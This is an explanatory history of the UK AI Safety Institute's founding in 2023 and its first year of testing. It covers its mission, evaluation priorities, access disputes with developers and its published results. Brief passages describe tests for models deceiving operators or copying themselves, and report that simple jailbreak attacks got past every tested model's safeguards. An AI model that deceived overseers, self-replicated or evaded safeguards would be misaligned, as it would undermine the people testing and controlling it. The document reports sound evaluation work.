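# The founding of the UK AI Safety Institute: its November 2023 mission and design

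## From taskforce to institute, April to November 2023

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and researches how to make them safer. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and renamed it in February 2025.

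The institute tests frontier AI, which the UK government defined in *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An evaluation systematically assesses a system's safety-relevant abilities, behaviour and safeguards, but does not give it a pass or fail mark. Safeguards are measures a developer builds in to stop people misusing a system, such as training a chatbot to refuse to help with a weapon. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model.

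### Why ministers wanted testers of their own

The American company OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught the British state off guard. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to AISI's founding paper, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The former party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague wrote in *A New National Purpose* (2023) that the government's advisory channels had missed both the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern chatbots) and its use in large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines.

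In its discussion paper, the UK government noted that researchers and users frequently found abilities in frontier models that pre-release testing had missed. A better-worded prompt, access to a web browser or a little extra training could draw out new abilities for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

Most testing took place inside the companies. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), complained in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that developers were "marking their own homework", a phrase that ministers and officials repeated all autumn. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the AI summit that November, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that OpenAI had finished its GPT-4 model in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, largely in-house with a few outside contractors. He thought that was responsible,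 but said that a private company does not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them, and that OpenAI could take six months only because it had no serious rival at the time. Donelan (2023) added in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that tests touching on national security could have "legal ramifications for private actors".

Sunak slightly overstated the case when he said that only the developers were testing. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before release to check whether their models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The field lacked an outside tester with access to state secrets, which a government could supply. The government would still need a company's permission to see an unreleased model, unless Parliament passed a law.

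The government had too few people who could do the work. In June 2023, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) disclosed this in its first progress report, which also included a remark by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt that nobody in government could get AI right.

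### A taskforce changes its purpose

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, whose original job was to help the UK build and adopt AI. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* announced the Taskforce's funding on 24 April 2023, a month after the government floated the idea in a review of foreign and security policy. Foundation models are systems trained on so much data that they can be used for many different tasks. The Taskforce would spend the £100 million on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British capability and faster growth. Donelan promised that the Taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

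Ten days before that announcement, the book and essay site Longreads featured a *Financial Times* essay by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI Report*. In the extract published as *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth warned of a "force beyond our control or understanding" and asked AI companies to compete less, spend more on safety research and accept some government oversight. According to a newspaper column reposted by Today in the Markets, he also called for legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath and for governments to set up an international agency for research on human-level AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN.

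By June the emphasis had shifted to safety. Opening London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak (2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*) presented the £100 million as "more funding to AI safety than any other government". Ministers had earmarked the same £100 million for infrastructure and procurement in April, and Sunak did not say how much of it would now pay for safety work, so the comparison deserves some caution.

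In the same speech, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, a commitment on which AISI's later work would depend. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that nobody had made clear what the companies would share. The government described the access in stronger terms over the following months. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote of "deep model access", and in October Sunak spoke of "privileged access" that the companies had "already" granted. Four days after that speech, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report that it was still working with the companies to secure this access.

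The day after the Tech Week speech, Blair and Hague published a plan for a state AI laboratory called Sentinel. It would test, understand and control advanced AI, and serve as the "brain" of a British and later an international regulator, because they expected regulation to remain a research problem for years. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation new national AI laboratory* reported that they also wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute, the existing national institute for AI, to make room for it. Like AISI, Sentinel was to be a state body that tested AI, but AISI has never been a regulator or part of one, and this later caused the most argument. Any influence Sentinel had on AISI is speculative, since neither Sunak's October speech nor the press release for AISI's launch mentions it.

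On 18 June the government made Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. In the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit, led by an outside investor, that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth had invested in AI start-ups, the field the Taskforce would be judging, and agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

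The comparison with the vaccine unit holds for speed and access to Downing Street, but it is weaker on money because the Taskforce was legally part of DSIT. It was under the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of the department, and the department's top civil servant was answerable for its accounts.

### Three, fifty, a hundred and fifty

On 7 September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told MPs, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name acknowledged its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The same day Hogarth announced an advisory board of seven. Three came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had run the OpenAI team that worked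 on making language models do what people intend. The other two were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and medical leader.

Hogarth wrote the progress reports like a founder updating investors, and chose to be judged by a single number, the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 in June, when Rajkumar was the team's only member, and over 50 eleven weeks later. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the second progress report (Hogarth, 2023), gives the total as 150 by 30 October.

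Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest part of the job, since the state could not match what AI companies paid. Within months of April, the government had still recruited Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, as research director, and Jade Leung, who had led work on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI.

The 150 years of experience are a much weaker measure of what the Taskforce could do. Hogarth never defined "frontier AI experience", and ChatGPT was not yet a year old, so most of those years must have gone into earlier kinds of machine learning. Gal kept a post at Oxford, and the reports do not explain how part-time members were counted. The total also does not show the size of the team. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported two dozen researchers with over 165 years of experience between them, or about seven years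 each, which made it a strong but small group. Hogarth nonetheless reported the rise from 50 to 150 as a tripling of the team's "capacity". Staff had gained this experience before they joined, mostly at universities and companies, so the total does not show how many models the team had tested, what it had found, or whether any developer had changed a product as a result.

The Taskforce got some of the expertise it lacked from partner organisations. By the end of October it had 11, including ARC Evals, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is deceiving the people in charge of it. The Taskforce's first visible product was a set of ten-minute demonstrations for the summit, on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and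 Technology Committee that in one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice to a user whose wording suggested a working-class background. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared alongside Clifford, admitted that much of the early work had not been peer reviewed.

### Bletchley and the testing agreement

Sunak announced the institute on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. Instead, it would build the ability to evaluate AI models inside government. His argument for understanding AI before legislating is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't specify how much understanding would be enough to start.

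The AI Safety Summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller session that covered testing, which China did not attend. Clifford denied any quarrel and gave a practical reason: Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and the session was for countries that already cooperated on security.

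Later accounts disagree about which companies took part in the session. The session's own record, a chair's statement of outcomes published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union and ten names from industry: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine companies because Google DeepMind belongs to Google. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) names only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and dates their promise of early access to before the summit. That list matches neither the June pledge, which did not include Microsoft, nor the November session. It may describe a separate undertaking or combine the two.

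The participants recognised that new models need rigorous assessment "before and after they are deployed", including for harmful abilities. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also test models, especially those "developed within their countries". Taken literally, this would leave most of the work to the US government, since nearly all the companies present were American. But the statement also preserves the right of other governments to protect their own citizens. The governments planned to invest in testing, share results where safe and work towards common standards.

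No company promises in the statement to hand over a model. Ministers and officials described the outcome in stronger terms. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, hailed a "landmark agreement" and thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen Britain's access. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed, in the statement itself, to give access for testing against extreme national security risks. A week later, DSIT said in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the companies would "support" independent testing of their next models. The companies may well have said more in the room than the text records, but anyone outside the room could hold them only to the text. Within months, there was a dispute over whether they had kept to the agreement.

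The government acknowledged that the agreement was not binding. Clifford told the committee that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, Sunak accepted that "binding requirements" would probably come in time but preferred to move quickly without them.

AISI opened the same day. Hogarth stayed on as chair, the advisory board carried over, and the Taskforce's researchers became the first staff. In *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, Markson (2023) reported for the civil service press that the other half of April's plan, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British capability, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. In the UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers gave AISI its first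 task, to have a testing process ready before the next generation of models came out in 2024. The announcement also included supportive statements from senior figures at seven of the companies whose models AISI hoped to test. Several said they looked forward to working with AISI, but none mentioned giving it access to a model.

On 8 November, almost five months after Sunak had announced the pledge, Clifford told MPs that the government was still negotiating the terms of that access with the three laboratories, in "hugely complex" agreements full of commercial and security secrets. Under a protection already in place, the companies would not log the questions AISI put to their models or use them to train later ones. The government had not asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run or alter it freely. Clifford's rule was that testers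 need a model in the form the public will get, so they could test a chatbot through its chat interface but would need the weights of a model that anyone may download.

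## What the November 2023 paper set out

The government created AISI without an Act of Parliament. The closest thing AISI has to a charter is its founding paper, a command paper, which ministers formally present to Parliament but which has no legal force. Donelan sent a copy to a House of Lords committee the day it was published, with a covering letter giving the mission, the reasons for it and the main limits in almost the same words. Ministers could later change AISI's job without a vote, and they expected to. In December 2023 Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government would "constantly have to evaluate" what AISI should or should not be doing.

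### The mission and the reasons for it

The UK government gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI improves quickly and in ways that people did not expect. AISI would do this by developing "sociotechnical infrastructure", meaning tools and expertise that deal with both the technology and its effects on people.

Taken literally, this mission is about what governments know. AISI could fulfil it by accurately warning ministers about a dangerous model, even if nobody then stopped the model's release. The aim is modest and realistic for a body without powers, but it is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have surprised ministers without AISI. In the launch press release, the UK government changed the wording to "prevent surprise", which no forecaster could achieve. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, no longer mentions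 surprise in its mission, which is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks.

The UK government gave three reasons for having a state body do this work. Developers did their own safety research, but they had no common standard, and outsiders could not verify their results. Only governments could run tests that touched on national security, because those tests required very sensitive knowledge. Ministers also needed to understand the technology better to make effective policy on it.

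National security is the strongest of these reasons for putting the testers inside government, since a university or charity could in principle check developers' results and advise ministers. But "only governments" is a slight overstatement. The Taskforce had already partnered with a private biosecurity consultancy, so outsiders could evidently do some of this work. The lack of a common standard is a weaker argument for AISI in particular, because binding industry standards usually come from a regulator, which AISI would not be. Mian also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the science of evaluation was so new that the case for public funding was "extremely high".

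The founding paper promises evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but does not promise independence from ministers. AISI was part of DSIT, and Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it would help with the government's response to the AI regulation consultation, as other officials would.

AISI had a wide remit that covered AI safety, AI security and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The UK government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including psychological, social and economic harms. It defined AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or leaks. The government acknowledged that people disagreed about what "frontier AI" and "advanced AI" meant, and promised to define them more clearly later. In the meantime, it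 included narrow systems, built for a single task, if they could do great harm. A program that only designs molecules could therefore fall within AISI's remit, although the previous month's discussion paper had defined frontier AI as general-purpose models.

### What AISI would test

Evaluation was the first of AISI's three functions, and the UK government named four priorities for it. The first was dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Testers would measure how much easier a model makes an attack, for example by helping someone with little training to carry out a cyber-attack or make a chemical weapon. The second, societal impacts, covered bias, manipulation, privacy, psychological effects and damage to democracy. The class bias that the Taskforce demonstrated at the summit is a small example.

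For system safety and security, testers would try to break a model's safeguards. They might run automated attacks on a whole system, write attacks by hand, or examine a single safeguard closely. The government already accepted that existing safeguards could not stop a determined person. For loss of control, the last priority, testers would look for a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track how useful AI systems were for building more powerful ones, since using them this way could make AI progress very fast.

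These tests need different kinds of access. Testers can look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards with access to the model alone. The government expected to study societal impacts partly through usage data and reports of incidents after release, and companies hold most of the usage data. Even on Clifford's generous reading, the Bletchley agreement covered only tests for extreme national security risks, so AISI had little assurance of getting the data it needed to study bias or psychological harm.

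### Warnings without verdicts

The UK government expected evaluations to act as an "early warning system" for some of the most concerning risks, but conceded that they might not find the full limits of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards worked. Testers can show that a model is able to plan a cyber-attack by getting it to do so, but if they fail, someone with a better prompt might still succeed. The government called the tendency of testers to underestimate a system the "evaluation-capability gap" and made it one of AISI's research topics.

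AISI could warn about a system's risks, but the government wrote that AISI would not aim to designate any system as "safe" and would have no responsibility for release decisions. The developer would still decide whether to release a system and would still have a duty to test it.

Clifford was less careful about this when he spoke to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week later. He hoped that government testing would lead to common standards for what it means "to say that a model is safe", and said businesses would adopt AI safely if someone could "reassure the public that the underlying models are safe". AISI could not offer that reassurance without contradicting its founding paper.

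The other main limit was legal. The UK government wrote that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Under a March 2023 white paper, existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, were to deal with AI in their own fields, and AISI would supply evidence to inform that approach. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that regulators mostly needed more skills and people, and few new powers. His one exception was general-purpose AI, where he said AISI could make "a unique contribution". This is also the weak point of the design, because AISI was responsible for the most powerful models but had no legal powers, which belonged to regulators responsible for particular uses of AI.

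The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether AISI would issue technical guidance to regulators, as the newly announced US institute was to do in America. Mian thought it was slightly too early to say, but suggested that AISI might, for example, work out whether AI models used in financial decisions could endanger the whole financial system, and pass its findings to the regulators. He said that nobody had yet done such an evaluation and that it was an open question whether anyone could.

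In December Donelan defended the lack of legislation to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, mainly by arguing that the next generation of models would arrive within six months, while a bill takes about a year to become law. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually. Her argument is a good reason to start testing before there was a law, but it does not explain why the government could not have begun work on a bill at the same time.

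The UK government left it to companies to act on AISI's early warnings. It wrote that it was developing processes for them to respond to AISI's findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks", but it did not describe those processes or say what it would do if a company disagreed with a finding or ignored it.

### Research that others would not do

AISI's second function was foundational research. The UK government reasoned that evaluations alone would not make AI safe, partly because they might have fundamental limitations and partly because governing AI takes more than assessing its risks. AISI would concentrate on work that universities and companies could not or did not do. The founding paper lists three kinds of project as examples.

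- *Products for AI governance.* These are practical tools for officials and regulators. One would be a secure way to question a model, or train it further, using sensitive data. Others would check training data for bias, give more people a say in how developers build a system, or verify that a system complies with the rules of the UK or another country.
- *The science of evaluations.* AISI would design better tests and work out what claims a given test result can support. It might also try to measure effects that spread thinly across society and so are hard to detect.
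- *New approaches to safer systems.* AISI might study how new abilities emerge in models, including the effects of training them on synthetic data or on data that other AI systems have generated. It might also look for ways to stop personalised assistants from trapping users in filter bubbles, where they see only views they already hold, and develop methods for releasing open-source models responsibly.

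The research on evaluations fits the rest of the plan best, since the government had just admitted how little a test could prove. The examples of safer systems are less convincing, because none is specifically a method for keeping a powerful system under human control, although loss of control was one of the four testing priorities. The government did say the list was only examples, and it planned to consult outsiders on AISI's first research agenda. AISI, now the AI Security Institute, later paid others to do some of this research too, and puts its grant funding for research into solutions at more than £15 million.

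### A trusted intermediary

The third function, information exchange, was meant to solve a problem that testing alone could not, which was that developers of advanced AI had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew. They also had reasons not to tell each other, because competition law restricts what rival firms may share and each firm wants to protect its intellectual property. The UK government suggested that AISI could act as a "trusted intermediary". A company that discovered a dangerous weakness, for instance, could report it to AISI, which could then warn ministers, other developers or foreign governments without passing on commercial secrets. For this to work, companies would have to trust AISI with confidential information, and everyone else would have to trust it not to withhold too much.

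The government listed other steps that AISI might support. One was a clear process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in AI systems already in use. Another was a clear process for companies to disclose information about their systems to the bodies responsible for public safety, where a regulator did not already provide one. AISI might also help set up an international panel of experts for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and share data on how people use AI.

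The government compared several of these ideas to established practice in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. The comparison is only partly fair, because British law requires nuclear operators and food businesses to report certain dangers to the authorities, while AISI was to set up its channels "on a voluntary basis". The founding paper is also vague about most of these steps, which it lists as things that information exchange "could include".

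AISI would send its findings to DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, a team that supports regulators, and to other countries where companies planned to release the models, as long as it could do so safely. By the launch, the UK government had agreed partnerships with the American institute and with Singapore. AISI would share less with the public. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government wanted to do as much as possible in the open, but that there were clear limits when testers dealt with national security. AISI would have to publish enough for people to trust its evaluations without helping anyone misuse a model.

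The most definite commitment under this heading was the *State of the Science* report, which the countries at Bletchley had agreed to produce. It would summarise existing research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI and make no policy recommendations. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on AISI's advisory board, to chair the writing group, and AISI would house the secretariat. Clifford cautiously compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the 28 countries would nominate experts, mostly academics, and that a small secretariat would "physically type the report". When an MP worried that the report would be out of date by the time so many people had agreed on it, Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would be in six months instead of a year.

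### Money, computers and people

The UK government promised to match the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed that much public money. The founding paper does not give the amount, but Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that £100 million would cover the financial years 2023 to 2024 and 2024 to 2025, and that funding would continue at that level until the end of the decade. An even split would be about £50 million a year.

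The condition left later governments free to cut the budget, but the funding has held up fairly well. DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025 to 2026 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, which it considers enough to maintain current operations. These sums are higher than the original average, though inflation will reduce the real value of a budget that stays flat for four years. Over the same period, DSIT expects its total research budget to grow faster than prices.

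AISI would also get priority access to the AI Research Resource, a network of publicly funded supercomputers that the UK government was spending £300 million to expand. The network included Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn, a smaller new machine in Cambridge. In December Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Dawn would be running within weeks and Isambard-AI in the summer of 2024, about when the government expected the next generation of models.

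Hogarth chaired AISI without pay, and the UK government would soon begin looking for a chief executive. It hoped to add to the Taskforce's researchers with secondees, staff lent temporarily by companies and civil society groups, some of which had already expressed interest. Secondees from AI companies would know the latest models better than almost anyone. But they might have to judge their own employer's products, or a rival's, before returning to their old jobs, and the founding paper contains no rules for handling that conflict of interest.

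MPs raised the wider problem of conflicts of interest in December. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she had gone through Hogarth's investments line by line, and that the department had built a dedicated capability to check other recruits. She did not commit to publishing the leadership team's outside interests. When the Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey suggested the committee would just have to take the department's word for it, Munby replied that this was how it usually worked in government.

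The Taskforce's work on AI adoption and British capability had stayed with DSIT's policy teams, so AISI did not have to promote the technology it was testing. The government nevertheless hoped that AISI's work would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI in Britain.

### "We will seek"

The government could not buy or build AISI's most important resource, access to frontier AI systems. It acknowledged that AISI's research and evaluations "will depend on" this access. It noted that the leading companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce, and wrote: "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute".

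The government did not treat the June pledge as automatically covering the new body, even though AISI had the same chair and researchers. It wanted access that would allow "unhindered" evaluations, but did not specify whether testers would see a model before its release, how long they would have, or whether they could examine a version without safeguards. Timing matters most for an early warning system, and the government said in the press release that AISI would test new models before and after release. A week after the launch, DSIT went further in a ministerial statement to Parliament, welcoming "commitments" from the companies to work with AISI "to allow for pre-deployment testing".

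The wording may be cautious partly because officials finished the founding paper before the companies met. The UK government's print version carries a production stamp of 1 November 2023, the day before Sunak's session on testing at Bletchley. But the paper already describes other points as "agreed" at the summit, including the plan to share test results with other countries, so officials were willing to write about some results in advance and chose not to do so for access. The cautious wording also fits the unfinished negotiations with the three leading laboratories.

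The online text carries an update date of 17 January 2024, but the government made no substantive change to the plan. The change log on DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2023), the web page that hosts the document, has only one entry for that day, "AI Safety Institute page added". Apart from house style, the only notable difference is that a sentence on misuse refers to using AI to "develop chemical weapons" in the print version and to "help develop" them in the online version. The passages on access, limits and funding are the same in both. The online text still had "will seek" in January, but this is weak evidence about how the negotiations were going, since nobody seems to have revised the document to keep it current.

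By 13 December, AISI had evaluated some existing models but none of the next generation. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the next-generation models were not yet ready to test.

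## The first year of testing and its critics, 2024

On 5 February 2024 Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that AISI had begun testing models before deployment, but he did not name the models or the companies. A year later TIME, in *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), identified three models that AISI had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Gemini Ultra came out first, so it was probably among the models Hogarth meant. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it found no significant new risks.

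AISI had 23 technical researchers in February, and Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May its *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at over 30. The new research directors were Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who took charge of the work on societal impacts.

### What AISI chose to test

On 9 February the AI Safety Institute published its approach to evaluations. It could not test every released model, so it would choose those most likely to have harmful abilities, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. Computing power is easy to compare, but it is a poor guide to harmful abilities in the narrow systems within the institute's remit, which may need very little of it.

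AISI planned to use four methods. Automated question sets would give a quick but shallow measure of a model's abilities. Experts would red-team the model by hand. Agent evaluations would test models that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Human uplift studies would compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to showing whether the model makes an attacker more capable, which is what a security official wants to know, but they are slow and expensive.

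The four priorities for testing resembled those of the founding paper, with some changes in scope.

| Founding paper, November 2023 | Approach to evaluations, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber-attacks or chemical weapons | Misuse, with work on chemical and biological abilities and on cyber-attacks |
| Societal impacts, including bias, manipulation, privacy and damage to democracy | Societal impacts, including how AI affects the people who use it and what they use it for |
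| System safety and security | Safeguards, and how well they withstand attack |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, including their ability to copy themselves, deceive people and create more capable AI |

The largest change was to societal impacts, where AISI no longer listed privacy or democracy. It had chosen risks that were "significant and plausible" and that it had the expertise to test, in-house or through partners. This was sensible for a small team, but it meant the priorities partly reflected whom AISI had managed to recruit.

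AISI also published some results from its work for the Bletchley summit. Language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In a test of class bias, a model advised a teenager with affluent parents to become a diplomat 93% of the time. It gave the same advice only 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent, and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. AISI cautioned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations.

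### The first published results

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first technical results on 20 May, just before the second AI summit, in Seoul. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five language models that were already on the market, which AISI identified only by colours.

For the cyber tests, AISI used puzzles in which the solver must get past a technical obstacle to find hidden text. It used 83 public puzzles for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students and 10 private ones commissioned from experts. Each model had three attempts at each puzzle. The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but made little progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the private puzzles, so they had probably not just memorised published answers.

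In chemistry and biology, AISI asked the models more than 600 private questions and compared their answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. However, in three of the four subject areas only two or three experts answered each question, so the comparison is weak. Another AI model marked the answers, and on partly correct ones it agreed with human markers less than they agreed with each other (0.52 against 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The questions tested knowledge, and someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

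AISI tested three of the models as agents, mainly on software tasks. Two completed 20 to 40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and the third completed fewer than 10%. The two better models finished none of the longer tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours.

The safeguards did badly. AISI put harmful questions to four models, first directly and then with simple attacks that needed only ordinary access. Most models usually refused the direct questions, although one answered up to 28% of a private set. Under attack, every model answered almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce accuracy on similar harmless questions, so the harmful answers may well have been correct too. This is the firmest of the May findings because a single success shows that a safeguard can fail.

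AISI gave each developer detailed findings about its own model. Because the published results did not name the models, customers could not tell whose safeguards were weakest, and the companies came under little public pressure to fix them. The ability scores soon went out of date. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models could complete half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from 9% in late 2023.

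AISI ran these tests on Inspect, its own software for writing, running and scoring evaluations, which it released that spring for anyone to use and modify for free. *Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that other governments and some of the leading developers were using Inspect by November. AISI had no power to tell others how to test models, but it could influence their methods by providing the software.

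### What the testers learned

In October the AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out a pilot system with three levels of testing. AISI would start with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If these showed a worrying jump in ability, staff would spend another week or two probing the model by hand. For the most serious cases, experts would attack the model for several weeks, and AISI might run human uplift studies. To save time, AISI designed its tests and outlined its report before it received the model. Even so, if a company handed over a model two weeks before launch, AISI would have time for little more than the automated tests.

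AISI also wanted more access than Clifford had thought necessary a year earlier. It wanted both the public version of a model and a version that the developer had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It asked to switch safeguards off, train the model further and see the company's own test results. The public version is enough for checking safeguards, but testers who see only that version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

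AISI had also begun to define capability thresholds, meaning specific abilities that should trigger action to reduce risk. The founding paper had not specified what would happen after a bad result, and thresholds could settle this in advance. But AISI still had no agreement with companies on where the thresholds should lie or what a company would have to do if its model reached one.

### The dispute over access

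By spring 2024 there was public doubt that companies were keeping their commitments. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested to their latest models before release. It did not say which three. It argued that testing means little unless someone can block a dangerous release, and called for laws to give AISI and other regulators that power and the right to see models and their training data. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, about twice AISI's budget at the time.

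MPs were more cautious about the reports that AISI had trouble getting access to models. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but called the access problems, "if accurate, a major concern". Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the Bletchley agreement. The agreement's text did not oblige anyone to hand over a model, but without a law, publicity was the only real sanction.

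AISI did not deny the reports. In its Fourth progress report, it wrote that it had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and would share more later. Both accounts may be true, since AISI could have tested Gemini Ultra while other companies held back. By November cooperation had improved, and Ilott and Leung listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced models.

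TIME later reported that officials negotiating access in 2023 had asked the companies for their model weights. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request when it became clear that a chat interface would be enough for its tests. This seems to conflict with Clifford's statement to MPs in November 2023 that the government had not asked for weights, unless he meant only the talks then under way. The companies also agreed not to log AISI's questions or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers would not type classified information into the models. Irving explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed help with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

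The government did not respond to the committee until January 2025, after a general election brought Labour to power. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, ministers welcomed the committee's findings on the need to legislate. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and by then the government also planned to give AISI a basis in law.

### How much a test can prove

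The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that evaluations could not yet show whether AI products were safe, a problem that a law on access would not have solved. Its report *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on a review of published research and on interviews, held between January and April 2024, with 16 experts from companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. The researchers found evaluations useful but insufficient on their own. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests it will pass. A small change after testing can alter a model's behaviour and undo its safeguards. A model's safety also depends on the product built on it and the people who use it, which a laboratory test of the model alone does not capture.

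AISI agreed with much of this. In October it wrote that the science was too young for certification, and it already advised repeating tests after major updates. It addressed the problem of context less fully. It had started studying how people interact with AI and offered grants for research on wider risks to society, but it still concentrated on models and did not test the products that hospitals or banks might buy.

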